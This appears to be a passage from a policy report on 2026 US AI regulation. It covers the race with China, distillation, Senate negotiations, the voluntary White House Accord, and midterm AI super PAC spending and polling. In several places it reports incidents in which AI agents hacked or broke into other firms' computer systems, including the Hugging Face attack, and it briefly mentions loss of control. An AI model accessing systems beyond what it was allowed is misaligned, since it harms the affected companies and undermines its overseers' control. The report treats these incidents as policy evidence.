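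The calculation also depends on the size of the lead. If the United States were only three months ahead and work stopped during reviews, the second model's review would erase that lead. Supporters of a review could deal with this by letting officials shorten it when a Chinese company was catching up, but then safety standards would be weakest when companies were in the greatest hurry.

### Whether Chinese progress depends on American progress

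The table is based on the assumption that China keeps to its own schedule whatever American companies do. Some advocates of regulation think this is wrong. ChinaTechNews' *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) summarizes an analysis that compares the United States to a speedboat towing China on water skis, meaning that China would slow down if the United States did.

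The tow rope in this comparison is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to imitate answers collected from a strong model. This takes far less computing power than learning to produce such answers from scratch, and Sheehan attributes China's reliance on distillation to its shortage of computing power. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic competes with these companies, and Shultz considers distillation a commercial concern rather than a threat to national security. But distillation can also threaten national security if it determines how quickly China catches up.

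If Chinese developers depended entirely on American models, a 45-day delay to an American model would also delay its Chinese equivalent by 45 days, and the American lead would stay at eight months even if work stopped during every review. Even if only half of each delay carried over to China, the lead would run out with the eleventh model, almost seven years from the start, instead of with the sixth.

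It is implausible that Chinese developers depend completely on American models, since Chinese models have sometimes ranked first and DeepSeek has published cheaper training methods that other developers have studied and used. Even a company that copies the leader through distillation can close most of the gap when the leader slows down, because it can keep improving until it has learned all it can from the available model. Distillation is therefore a reason to doubt that China would overtake a slower United States, but a weaker reason to think that the American lead would stay the same size.

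Keeping a model off the market delays distillation, because a Chinese company can distill only a model it can send questions to. But it doesn't stop a thief who gets into the developer's computers from taking the model's weights before release. If that happened during a government review, a Chinese company might put the model to use before its American developer could. Anyone who wants American companies to hold back finished models therefore has a strong reason to require better security first.

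Security also has an advantage over a slowdown, because it can delay China without delaying the United States much. Someone who cares only about winning the race should still want strict rules on guarding model weights, even if they cost companies some money and cause some inconvenience.

### China's rules and whether it would slow down

China regulates AI, though the race argument often portrays it as a country without AI rules. Its government issued rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, on deepfakes in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must pass a security assessment and register its model with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions and requires the model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label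 AI-generated content. Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* describes these rules as an extensive framework for regulating AI risks.

This is closer to licensing than anything in SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. American opponents of licensing warn that it would let China win, but Chinese companies have narrowed the gap while operating under such a system. The comparison is imperfect because the Chinese tests mostly cover political content, and officials can check whether a chatbot criticizes the Party faster than they can check whether it can help design a pathogen. Chinese regulators published a framework in 2025 that discusses loss of control and weapons, but it is guidance rather than law.

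China regulates AI, but that does not mean it would slow down. Rapley (2026) writes in *America and China are stuck in different AI races* that Beijing takes many of the dangers more seriously than Washington does, and has pressed employers to slow job losses. But he thinks Beijing does not intend to slow its own progress over a danger it sees as American. He writes that recursive self-improvement does not appear imminent in China, and that Chinese authorities are happy for the United States to stop if it fears it is building a monster. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consulting firm, also expects Xi to "pursue his own agenda."

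Chinese developers make a race argument too. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post in which Liu, the DeepSeek engineer, predicts that AI will soon match or surpass him at his specialty. Liu writes that if he delayed his company's training, other companies' models would "develop all the same," so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race." An American engineer could make the same argument, and Coxon hoped that this shared problem would make it easy for the two countries to agree on "mutual slowing."

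China has reasons both to reject a mutual slowdown and to accept one. A slowdown now would keep it behind the United States, and it would have to trust a rival that was restricting its access to chips. But Chinese leaders also have reason to fear an American breakthrough they could not match, and the Party has a strong interest in keeping AI under control. The evidence suggests that China would not automatically follow an American slowdown, though it does not show that China would refuse a deal that gave it something in return. One possible concession is access to chips, which Amodei and most supporters of export controls in Congress do not want to offer.

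### Whether a lead would last

Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" assumes the race has a finish line. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that a country can lead in many things, including models, robots, factories and drones. The best American model might solve harder math problems while China uses AI in more factories and vehicles. A small advantage in models would not let either country dominate the other militarily unless it could also build the weapons and get past the other's defenses.

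The claim has little historical support, at least for ordinary technologies. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just four years, and this did not stop the Soviet Union from becoming a rival superpower. American companies have led in AI for longer, but they did so by repeatedly releasing better models, not because an early success made them impossible to catch.

Recursive self-improvement is the best reason to think AI could be different. Suppose AI systems made research four times as fast in the leading country, and the other country had not reached that stage. An eight-month lead would then equal 32 months of progress at the old pace, and it could keep growing. The leader might develop cyberweapons or defenses against nuclear missiles before its rival could respond. An American who expects this within a few years has good reason to worry about even a short delay,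 since a 45-day review would hold up research that used to take six months.

But the same speed makes the technology more dangerous. Researchers would have 45 days to understand changes that used to take six months, and the country that got there first would be the first to face any loss of control. Bauschard finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that AI systems may escape human control, but when he writes about China he assumes they will obey whichever government has them.

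A large lead could also provoke China, as *Superintelligence Strategy* implied. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. That is a reason to prefer a lead long enough to allow caution but not so large that China thinks it has one last chance to act.

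### Falling behind compared with losing control

Those who oppose a slowdown can make a good case without calling the danger a hoax. Nobody knows exactly how large the American lead is, and one theft could erase it. China has promised nothing, and the United States could not easily tell whether a secret Chinese project was obeying a limit. On this view, if the United States slowed down, the risk of losing control of AI would come from China instead, and there would be an added risk of Chinese domination. Leavy (2026) takes Trump's side for this kind of reason in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

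Supporters of a slowdown can reply that a lead makes a country safer only if the country uses it to be careful. People at the leading companies say the technology is improving faster than their ability to control it. If one of those companies caused a catastrophe, the United States might lose its lead anyway when the government shut down data centers in response. China may also agree to some forms of cooperation only if it sees the United States accept limits on its own companies.

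Both cases depend on how bad the two outcomes are and how much a delay changes their chances. Suppose six months of extra caution lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2 percentage points and raised the chance of a Chinese lead by 10 points. The delay would be worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be more than five times as bad as the Chinese lead. Someone who fears human extinction will easily accept that it would be, but someone thinking of an attack that kills 50 people, the scale in California's law, will not. These numbers are invented, and no one has good estimates of the real ones, but the example shows why Trump and Coxon could agree about China and still disagree about slowing down.

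The available evidence suggests that the United States could hold short reviews and keep its lead. After a review of a few weeks that let companies keep working, it would still be more than six months ahead by the Commerce Department's estimate, and further ahead if Chinese companies depend on copying. The evidence does not support slowing down alone for the year or two that Amodei would like, because that would probably erase the lead. For a slowdown that long, the American and Chinese governments would need a way to check what is happening in each other's data centers, and a hotline for reporting incidents would not let them do that.

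## The Senate talks and the White House Accord

While Trump was calling the alarm about AI a hoax, Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz were negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. On September 10, 2026, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill the following week. By September 29 the talks were at a standstill, Cruz had blocked a different safety bill, and six companies had signed a voluntary agreement with Trump.

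### The bill Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar discussed

Most of what is known about the bill comes from Senate aides and lobbyists who spoke to Reuters. It would have created a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Because this duty is limited to catastrophes, it gives companies much less reason to make their models avoid upsetting subjects than Marsha Blackburn's broader duty does.

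Three days later, Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary could have demanded proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, and could have sent government auditors to test its products. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, developers hire their own assessors.

The duty depends on what counts as "reasonable," which Reuters could not find out. American courts often judge carelessness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a test costs $1 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 1 in 1,000. The test prevents $10 million in expected damage, so a company that skipped it would be careless. If it lowers the chance by only 1 in 100,000, it prevents $100,000 in damage on average, and the company could reasonably skip it. Nobody can measure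 such small chances well, so a developer and the commerce secretary could sincerely disagree about nearly every precaution. A developer could also argue that losing ground to China is part of a precaution's cost.

The government could have blocked the release of models it considered unsafe, and developers could have challenged its decisions in federal court. Reuters did not report a free speech dispute among the negotiators, but this power could look like a prior restraint if publishing a model is speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must go to court quickly and prove that the film is unprotected, rather than leave the exhibitor to sue. A bill that left the developer to sue would be easier to attack, though a court might not treat a commercial chatbot like a film. The senators were still discussing how much power the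 government should have.

The bill would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as a criminal using AI to design a nuclear or biological weapon. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had proposed a similar trade in the House, but here each side would have given up more. Democrats would have gotten a binding duty and a power to stop releases, neither of which was in the June draft. Cruz, whose 2025 program had contained no safety duties for developers, would have gotten preemption.

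### What divided the senators

The day after Gold reported momentum, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators differed over how far the bill should go. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, had posted her concerns on X that week. "Meaningful legislation," she wrote, would require experts at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help someone develop biological or nuclear weapons. Her complaint is understandable, because a duty of care lets the developer decide first what is safe enough, while required testing lets government scientists check for themselves.

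Klobuchar wanted testing too, and said the bill should require developers to work with government experts to "verify and test models." Cruz described his aim more narrowly, as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats." A bill limited to those risks would not have covered AI agents that attack other companies' computers on their own, as in the Hugging Face attack, although such attacks had caused much of the alarm.

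Competition with China does not seem to have been what divided them. Thune, the Senate's most powerful Republican, raised it to defend the bill, telling reporters that Congress could guard against the gravest dangers and still protect the country's "ability to stay ahead in the AI race." He was rejecting the race argument's premise that rules must slow American developers, at least for rules of this kind.

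The calendar was a more obvious obstacle. Rozen noted on September 11 that the House would meet for only one week before the November 3 elections and the Senate for three. Trump was another obstacle. On September 14 he said existing law already gave the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which suggested he would not sign a new AI law. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators if all of them vote. A Democrat considering trading state laws for federal ones had to consider that Trump might block the bill, leaving only a record of the concession.

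Some senators tried to pass narrower legislation. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate on September 16 to pass a bill requiring a kill switch that the companies would control. The House version, by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the government order a company to use the switch. Kennedy thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections and probably during the session after them, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*.

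On the morning of September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks had stalled, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the elections and the start of the new Congress in January.

In early October, Cantwell released her own framework for addressing "catastrophic" AI risks. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* calls it comprehensive and notes that, on the same day, a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. As a senior committee member, Cantwell would have had little reason to publish an alternative if she had expected the bill under negotiation to satisfy her.

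The three main frontier AI bills that Hashim and colleagues compared in December all leave stronger state laws in place, so none is the deal Cruz wanted. He has little time left to get it, because he will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take control of the Senate in January. Cantwell would normally be next in line, so any later version of the bill is likely to include the laboratory tests she asked for, and Republicans will have to offer more in return for preemption.

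### Warner's bill and Cruz's objection

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had his own bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would create a safety board, give the government access to new models 45 days before release, and require incident reports.

The bill came up on September 29 under a procedure called unanimous consent, in which a senator asks the Senate to pass a bill immediately, without debate or a recorded vote. The bill passes if nobody objects. The Senate handles most of its routine business this way, but senators also use the procedure for bills they know someone will oppose, because it makes the opponent object in public. Cruz objected, which stopped the bill.

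One objection doesn't show how many senators would have voted for the bill. The bill also remained pending, so the Senate could still take it up in the ordinary way, which requires 60 votes to end debate. But the Senate was about to leave for the elections, so nobody had time to try that.

The race argument applies most directly to the 45-day review. The United States would lose little of its lead if developers could keep working on their next models during the review, especially since companies already spend time testing finished models and could give officials access during that time. But early access would raise the same security objection as Blackburn's testing program, unless officials tested the models on the developers' own computers.

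The incident reports would be more useful than early access for accidents like the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing. A report would not have prevented the attack, but officials and other companies could have learned from it what to look for.

### What the companies signed

Hours after Cruz and Klobuchar's comments appeared, Trump met technology executives at the White House and released the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed it. Despite its name, the accord also covers AI that does not surpass people. Trump signed an executive order the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

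The one-page agreement calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by company boards. The companies promised to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also promised to try to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

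The promise about hacking responds directly to the summer's incidents. The audit promise is weaker than it sounds, because auditors would check whether a system does what its designers intended. A model could pass even if its developer's requirements were too lax. The standard suits loss of control fairly well, but a model that willingly answers a terrorist's questions about pathogens would fail only if its developer meant it to refuse.

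Public companies have long had similar layers of checks on their accounts. The energy company Enron had an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee its books when it collapsed in 2001. Congress responded the next year with a law that required executives to personally certify their companies' accounts and created a body to inspect auditors. The AI companies have adopted the structure of financial auditing, but without the legal penalties that enforce it.

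Trump said at the signing that he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety. He soon announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, so he knows how audits work. But his current job puts the project under the intelligence agencies, and Trahan had warned that the public would not be able to see it there.

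In December the administration set the first deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the standards are settled, which may save time but also lets a company hire an auditor it expects to be undemanding.

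### What happens if a company breaks its promise

Trump called the Accord "morally binding," but it is not legally binding. A company that ignored it would probably face bad publicity and an angry president. An angry president can do a lot of harm to an AI company, as when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. But this enforcement depends on how the president feels about the company, and he might overlook a violation by one he likes.

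Existing laws might still apply if a company broke its promise. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and in 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its promises about privacy. A similar case about AI safety would be difficult, because the commission would have to show that a one-page pledge misled consumers. The commission's leaders, whom Trump appointed, would also have to be willing to bring the case.

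California law offers a better way to enforce the Accord. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its safety framework, so if the company added its outside audits to that framework and then skipped them, the state attorney general could sue. As a voluntary agreement, the Accord cannot override the state law. If Congress preempted SB 53 without creating an equivalent federal duty, it would remove one of the few ways to hold the companies to what they signed.

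### The Accord compared with Warner's bill

| | Warner's bill | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding, if Congress passed it | None of its own |
| Outside oversight | A safety board | Auditors hired by the companies |
| Access before release | For the government, 45 days ahead | Not among the reported commitments |
| Incidents | Companies must report them | Companies promise to prevent unintended hacking, but no duty to report is among the reported commitments |
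| Status in December 2026 | Blocked since September 29 | In effect, with auditors due by December 31 |

Auditors under the Accord might learn more than the government would under Warner's bill, because a company may trust its own contractor with records it would fight to keep from officials. The auditors could also examine a model during development. But an auditor has to persuade the company to act and, unlike the government, is paid by the company, which can hire someone else next year.

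The incident reports are the clearest loss. A company that discovers its agents have broken into another firm's systems has good commercial reasons to keep quiet. California and, from January 1, New York require reports of some incidents, but the Accord adds no known duty to report incidents to the federal government. A commitment to do so would have placed little burden on the companies and given the new task force useful information.

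The Accord largely avoids the compelled speech objection, because the First Amendment does not stop companies from making promises. But it could raise Cruz's concern about informal government pressure, since all six signatories need the administration's goodwill. This is not a serious problem while the requests are for audits, which Congress could probably require by law. It would become one if a president used the same pressure to change what a chatbot tells users about politics. A statute would at least put the limits of the government's power in writing.

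### The case for self-regulation

Supporters of the Accord argue that it gets the companies to take responsibility without slowing them down. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" and said he would not "stifle" a technology that he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution. Vance promoted working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that safety "is how trust is earned," which implies that the companies will be careful to avoid losing customers.

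This case has several strengths. The companies know their systems better than any agency does, and they can change a bad audit procedure in a week, while Congress might need years to fix a bad statute. A joint promise also reduces the risk that a careful company will lose customers to a careless rival. The Accord was also actually agreed, which took only seven signatures. A law would have needed 60 votes in the Senate, passage by a House that was hardly in session and the signature of a president who opposed it. The Accord did not end the Senate talks, which Cruz and Klobuchar had already said were stuck, but it may have made restarting them seem less urgent.

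The connection to China comes mainly from Trump, who had said two weeks earlier that he wanted to keep the American lead. He was also unwilling to slow down by agreement with Beijing. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that week that he had rejected such calls days after he and Xi agreed on a channel for discussing AI safety. Self-regulation fits both views because it responds to the public's worry without committing the United States to anything China has not accepted.

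But the race argument is a reason to prefer light rules to heavy ones, not a reason to prefer voluntary commitments to laws. A serious audit takes just as long whether a company has promised it or a statute requires it. If the Accord reduces the US lead less than a statute with the same commitments would, that must be because companies can adjust or skip the audits. Adjusting them may be sensible, but companies would be most tempted to skip them when they were hurrying because a Chinese competitor was catching up, which is also when mistakes are likely.

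The Accord also does not cover Chinese developers, since all six signatories are American. A statute like the FRONTIER Act would at least apply to Chinese companies that sell their models in the United States.

### The critics' reply

Safety and consumer groups had made the main objection to the Accord before it existed, telling the Senate in mid-September that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow and that the government should set the standards. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

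News on the day of the signing supported the critics. According to Basu, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, people at OpenAI had already seen the danger, and an internal safety team, which the companies must now form, would not have helped unless executives had to listen to it.

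An earlier set of promises gives some evidence of what to expect. In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including outside testing and protection of model weights. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about keeping these commitments. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security that they sensibly didn't describe in public, but outsiders could not confirm that the companies were keeping the promise that matters most for stopping Chinese theft.

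Critics are also suspicious because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, attended the White House meeting, and he and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation does not prove that he bought lenient treatment, and Trump favored light regulation before it was made. But it is a good reason to publish the auditors' findings, so that the public does not have to rely on the companies or the president to say whether the promises were kept.

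One signatory, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, told reporters that the Accord was only "a start." The text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations," and Open Magazine reported that Washington was considering giving the agreement legal force. That would make the audits mandatory, and the Senate would have to settle the questions that stalled its talks, including who decides whether a precaution is good enough and whether states may require more.

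## The 2026 midterm campaign and what voters made of the China argument

When the Senate talks stalled on September 29, five weeks before the midterm elections, people with a stake in AI had already spent tens of millions of dollars on the campaign. Most of that money came through Leading the Future, a network that opposes strict regulation, and Public First, a network that supports it. Leading the Future uses the race argument to explain its policy, but most of its advertisements were about other subjects.

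### Where the money came from

Both networks use super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that the group has received $125 million from OpenAI's Greg Brockman, his wife, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. By early November, the group had given $20 million each to Think Big, which advertises to Democrats, and American Mission, which advertises to Republicans.

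Public First also has one super PAC for each party. Its main donor is Anthropic, which gave $40 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation also speaks for Public First.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave money to the nonprofit on condition that none of it go to elections. The condition may make little difference, because the nonprofit can still spend other donors' money on elections. The nonprofit gave its three super PACs about $24 million and does not have to disclose its other donors.

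AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to such groups before the election, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The groups had spent less than half of that on races by November 6. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, puts total spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, of which $27.9 million came from groups that want light regulation. The other $44.4 million came from Public First, its allies, and groups funded by teachers' unions, tech workers and Democratic donors.

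Leading the Future's side had the richer backers but spent less. Its network finished the campaign with more than $20 million unspent and had reported no new donations for the third quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. The campaign finance observers he interviewed thought the industry had realized how much the public disliked it. That is plausible, but a group that wants allies in both parties also has a simpler reason to prefer safe seats, because the candidates it supports there will almost certainly win.

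### What the advertisements were about

According to Citation Needed, which tracks political spending by technology companies, Leading the Future wants a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules. The group's argument is close to Adam Thierer's. In November 2025, it announced that it would try to defeat Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act. Its leaders said that laws like his would slow American progress and open the way for China to win.

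Voters heard little of the China argument from AI super PACs. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that most of these groups' advertisements in the state did not explicitly mention AI. Koltai studied more than 300 online campaigns and found the same tendency across the country. Leading the Future funded an advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior." Public First's super PACs also praised or criticized Trump depending on the audience.

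Leading the Future copied this approach from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily in 2024 on advertisements that seldom mentioned cryptocurrency. A super PAC needs its candidate to win, so it talks about whatever persuades voters in that district. This makes the election result nearly useless as a measure of what voters think about AI.

The China argument reached the public mostly outside the campaigns for particular candidates. Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, ran advertisements against "state-by-state AI rules," according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. It also paid for a social media campaign. According to WIRED's report *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers*, marketing agencies offered influencers fees such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. An employee of one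 agency said the client wanted "a push to mention China and America and why beating China is so important." Viewers would not necessarily learn from such a video that anyone wanted to block state laws.

Democrats talked about the industry more openly. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor with advertisements about holding technology companies accountable. A few of the advertisements warned about the dangers of AI, but the usual subjects were data centers, the cost of living and corruption in Washington. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies, and it treats the number of advertisements as proof that the message works. A Washington Post analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *Key Takeaways from Midterm Campaign Advertising* (2026), found that campaign advertisements were "all about the economy." Both findings can be right,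 because candidates often cited data centers as a reason for high electricity bills.

### The race against Alex Bores

Bores ran for an open House seat in Manhattan, in a district so Democratic that the June 23 primary would decide the race. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

One of Leading the Future's early advertisements criticized Bores's AI law and called for a national policy. Later ones attacked him for having worked at Palantir, whose software helps Immigration and Customs Enforcement carry out deportations, even though one of the network's donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded the company. Bores says he quit over that work. The network did not lead with the Chinese threat, which was unlikely to win over Democratic primary voters in Manhattan.

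Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, by 39.1 percent to 35.0 percent. He told supporters, "I didn't get in this race to make a point about AI."

His defeat is weak evidence that voters rejected AI safety rules, since Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) notes. Lasher also had the support of Jerry Nadler, the popular congressman who was retiring. Nor was Bores short of money. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* puts spending on his side at $19.26 million, more than twice what Leading the Future spent. (Sledge's total for the race is lower, $21.3 million for both sides, probably because he counted only the two main networks.)

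The margin was four points, so the attacks could have decided the race. But they also made Bores nationally known and gave safety donors a reason to spend on him. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, told Fortune (2026) that it was too early to call any of the AI groups' strategies a complete success or failure.

One narrow defeat was probably not enough to frighten other legislators away from bills like the RAISE Act, if that was Leading the Future's aim. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a House seat in San Francisco in November with Public First's support.

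### Polls on safety, speed and China

Pollsters asked voters about the trade-off much more directly than the campaigns did. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports the results of a 2025 Gallup survey on the question, conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to help the United States compete with China in technology. *Trump and AI*, a survey of likely voters, used a much shorter question. *The AI Safety Majority* comes from the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation.

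None of those questions presented losing to China as a consequence of choosing safety, but questions in two other surveys did. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz) describes one, published by Change Research, a firm that works mostly for Democrats. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes the other, a Politico poll.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Answer |
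|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | US adults, 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% for keeping the rules |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% for standards |
| *Trump and AI* | 1,007 likely voters, September 2026 | Safety or innovation as the priority | 76% to 12% for safety |
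| Swartz | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Stricter regulation, even if it might give China the lead | A majority for stricter regulation |
| Goddard | Politico poll, September 2026 | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind in order to reduce the risk | Split |

Respondents overwhelmingly choose safety when the alternative is speed or innovation, which few people value for their own sake. The result is closer when the alternative is falling behind. The wording may not explain the whole difference, because the surveys also differ in date, sample and the safety measure proposed. For example, "stricter regulation" is a milder request than slowing down.

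A survey from 2024 or earlier by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, is better evidence that mentioning China can change people's opinions, because it asked the same people the same question twice. At first, 19 percent wanted policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. After the pollsters raised the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 33 percent did. Even then, two-thirds of respondents did not want this, and people who have just heard one side of an argument may not hold their new opinion for long.

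The China argument seems to work mainly on Republicans. In *Trump and AI*, whose question did not mention China, 80 percent of Democrats, 77 percent of independents and 73 percent of Republicans put safety first, a small gap by the standards of American politics. In the Politico poll, Trump's voters were particularly likely to care about keeping the lead. This is consistent with how many Republicans in Congress resist new duties on AI companies.

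Politico also found that 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Some of them probably still opposed a slowdown, perhaps because they expected China to build the same systems anyway.

Many people support a pause on advanced AI and also worry that another country will win the AI race. The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,509 adults in the summer of 2025. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67 percent favored a pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place. In the same survey, 60 percent were at least somewhat concerned about foreign nations winning the AI race, according to Verasight's *A majority worry about other nations winning the AI race*. At least a quarter of respondents must have held both views. The pause question did not mention other countries, so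 it did not make respondents weigh a pause against the risk of losing the race.

When people rate goals separately, competing with China comes fairly low. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China. A June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026) suggests another difficulty for the race argument, since 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12 percent thought the United States was. Trump's case for protecting the American lead may puzzle people who think there isn't one, or it may make them want the country to move faster.

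Opinion probably moved toward caution during 2026. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) describes five national polls from that year in which 55 to 77 percent of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each poll worded its question differently. In October, *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that voters in both states preferred safety measures to winning the AI race. In December, the newsletter Transformer headlined its own poll "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown." Voters who want a slowdown may still not accept one that lets China take the lead.

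All the questions about falling behind are flawed because they require people to assume that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead, which is disputed. A voter who thinks a short review would barely reduce the lead has no way to say so.

### What the election result shows

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats on November 3 and will control both chambers from January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, write that AI was rarely the headline issue in the campaign. In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more said the same of other issues, including corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*. The question also combined AI with data centers, which many people oppose because of their electricity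 use and noise. Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. This was the election's clearest result on anything related to AI, but it had little to do with catastrophic risk or China.

The candidates' results followed party much more closely than AI policy. Leading the Future's candidates in the three competitive races Gage lists, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina, were all Republicans, and all lost. Public First had the opposite position on regulation, but most of its Republicans also lost, while its Democrats won. In Florida's 25th district, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat supported by Leading the Future, beat Scott Singer, a Republican supported by Public First. If voters had been choosing mainly on AI safety, Singer should have won.

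The results therefore suggest that supporting AI regulation did not prevent Democrats from winning control of Congress, and that Leading the Future's money could not save Republicans in a bad year for their party. They do not show that voters weighed the race with China against the risk of catastrophe and chose safety, because the campaigns rarely presented that choice.

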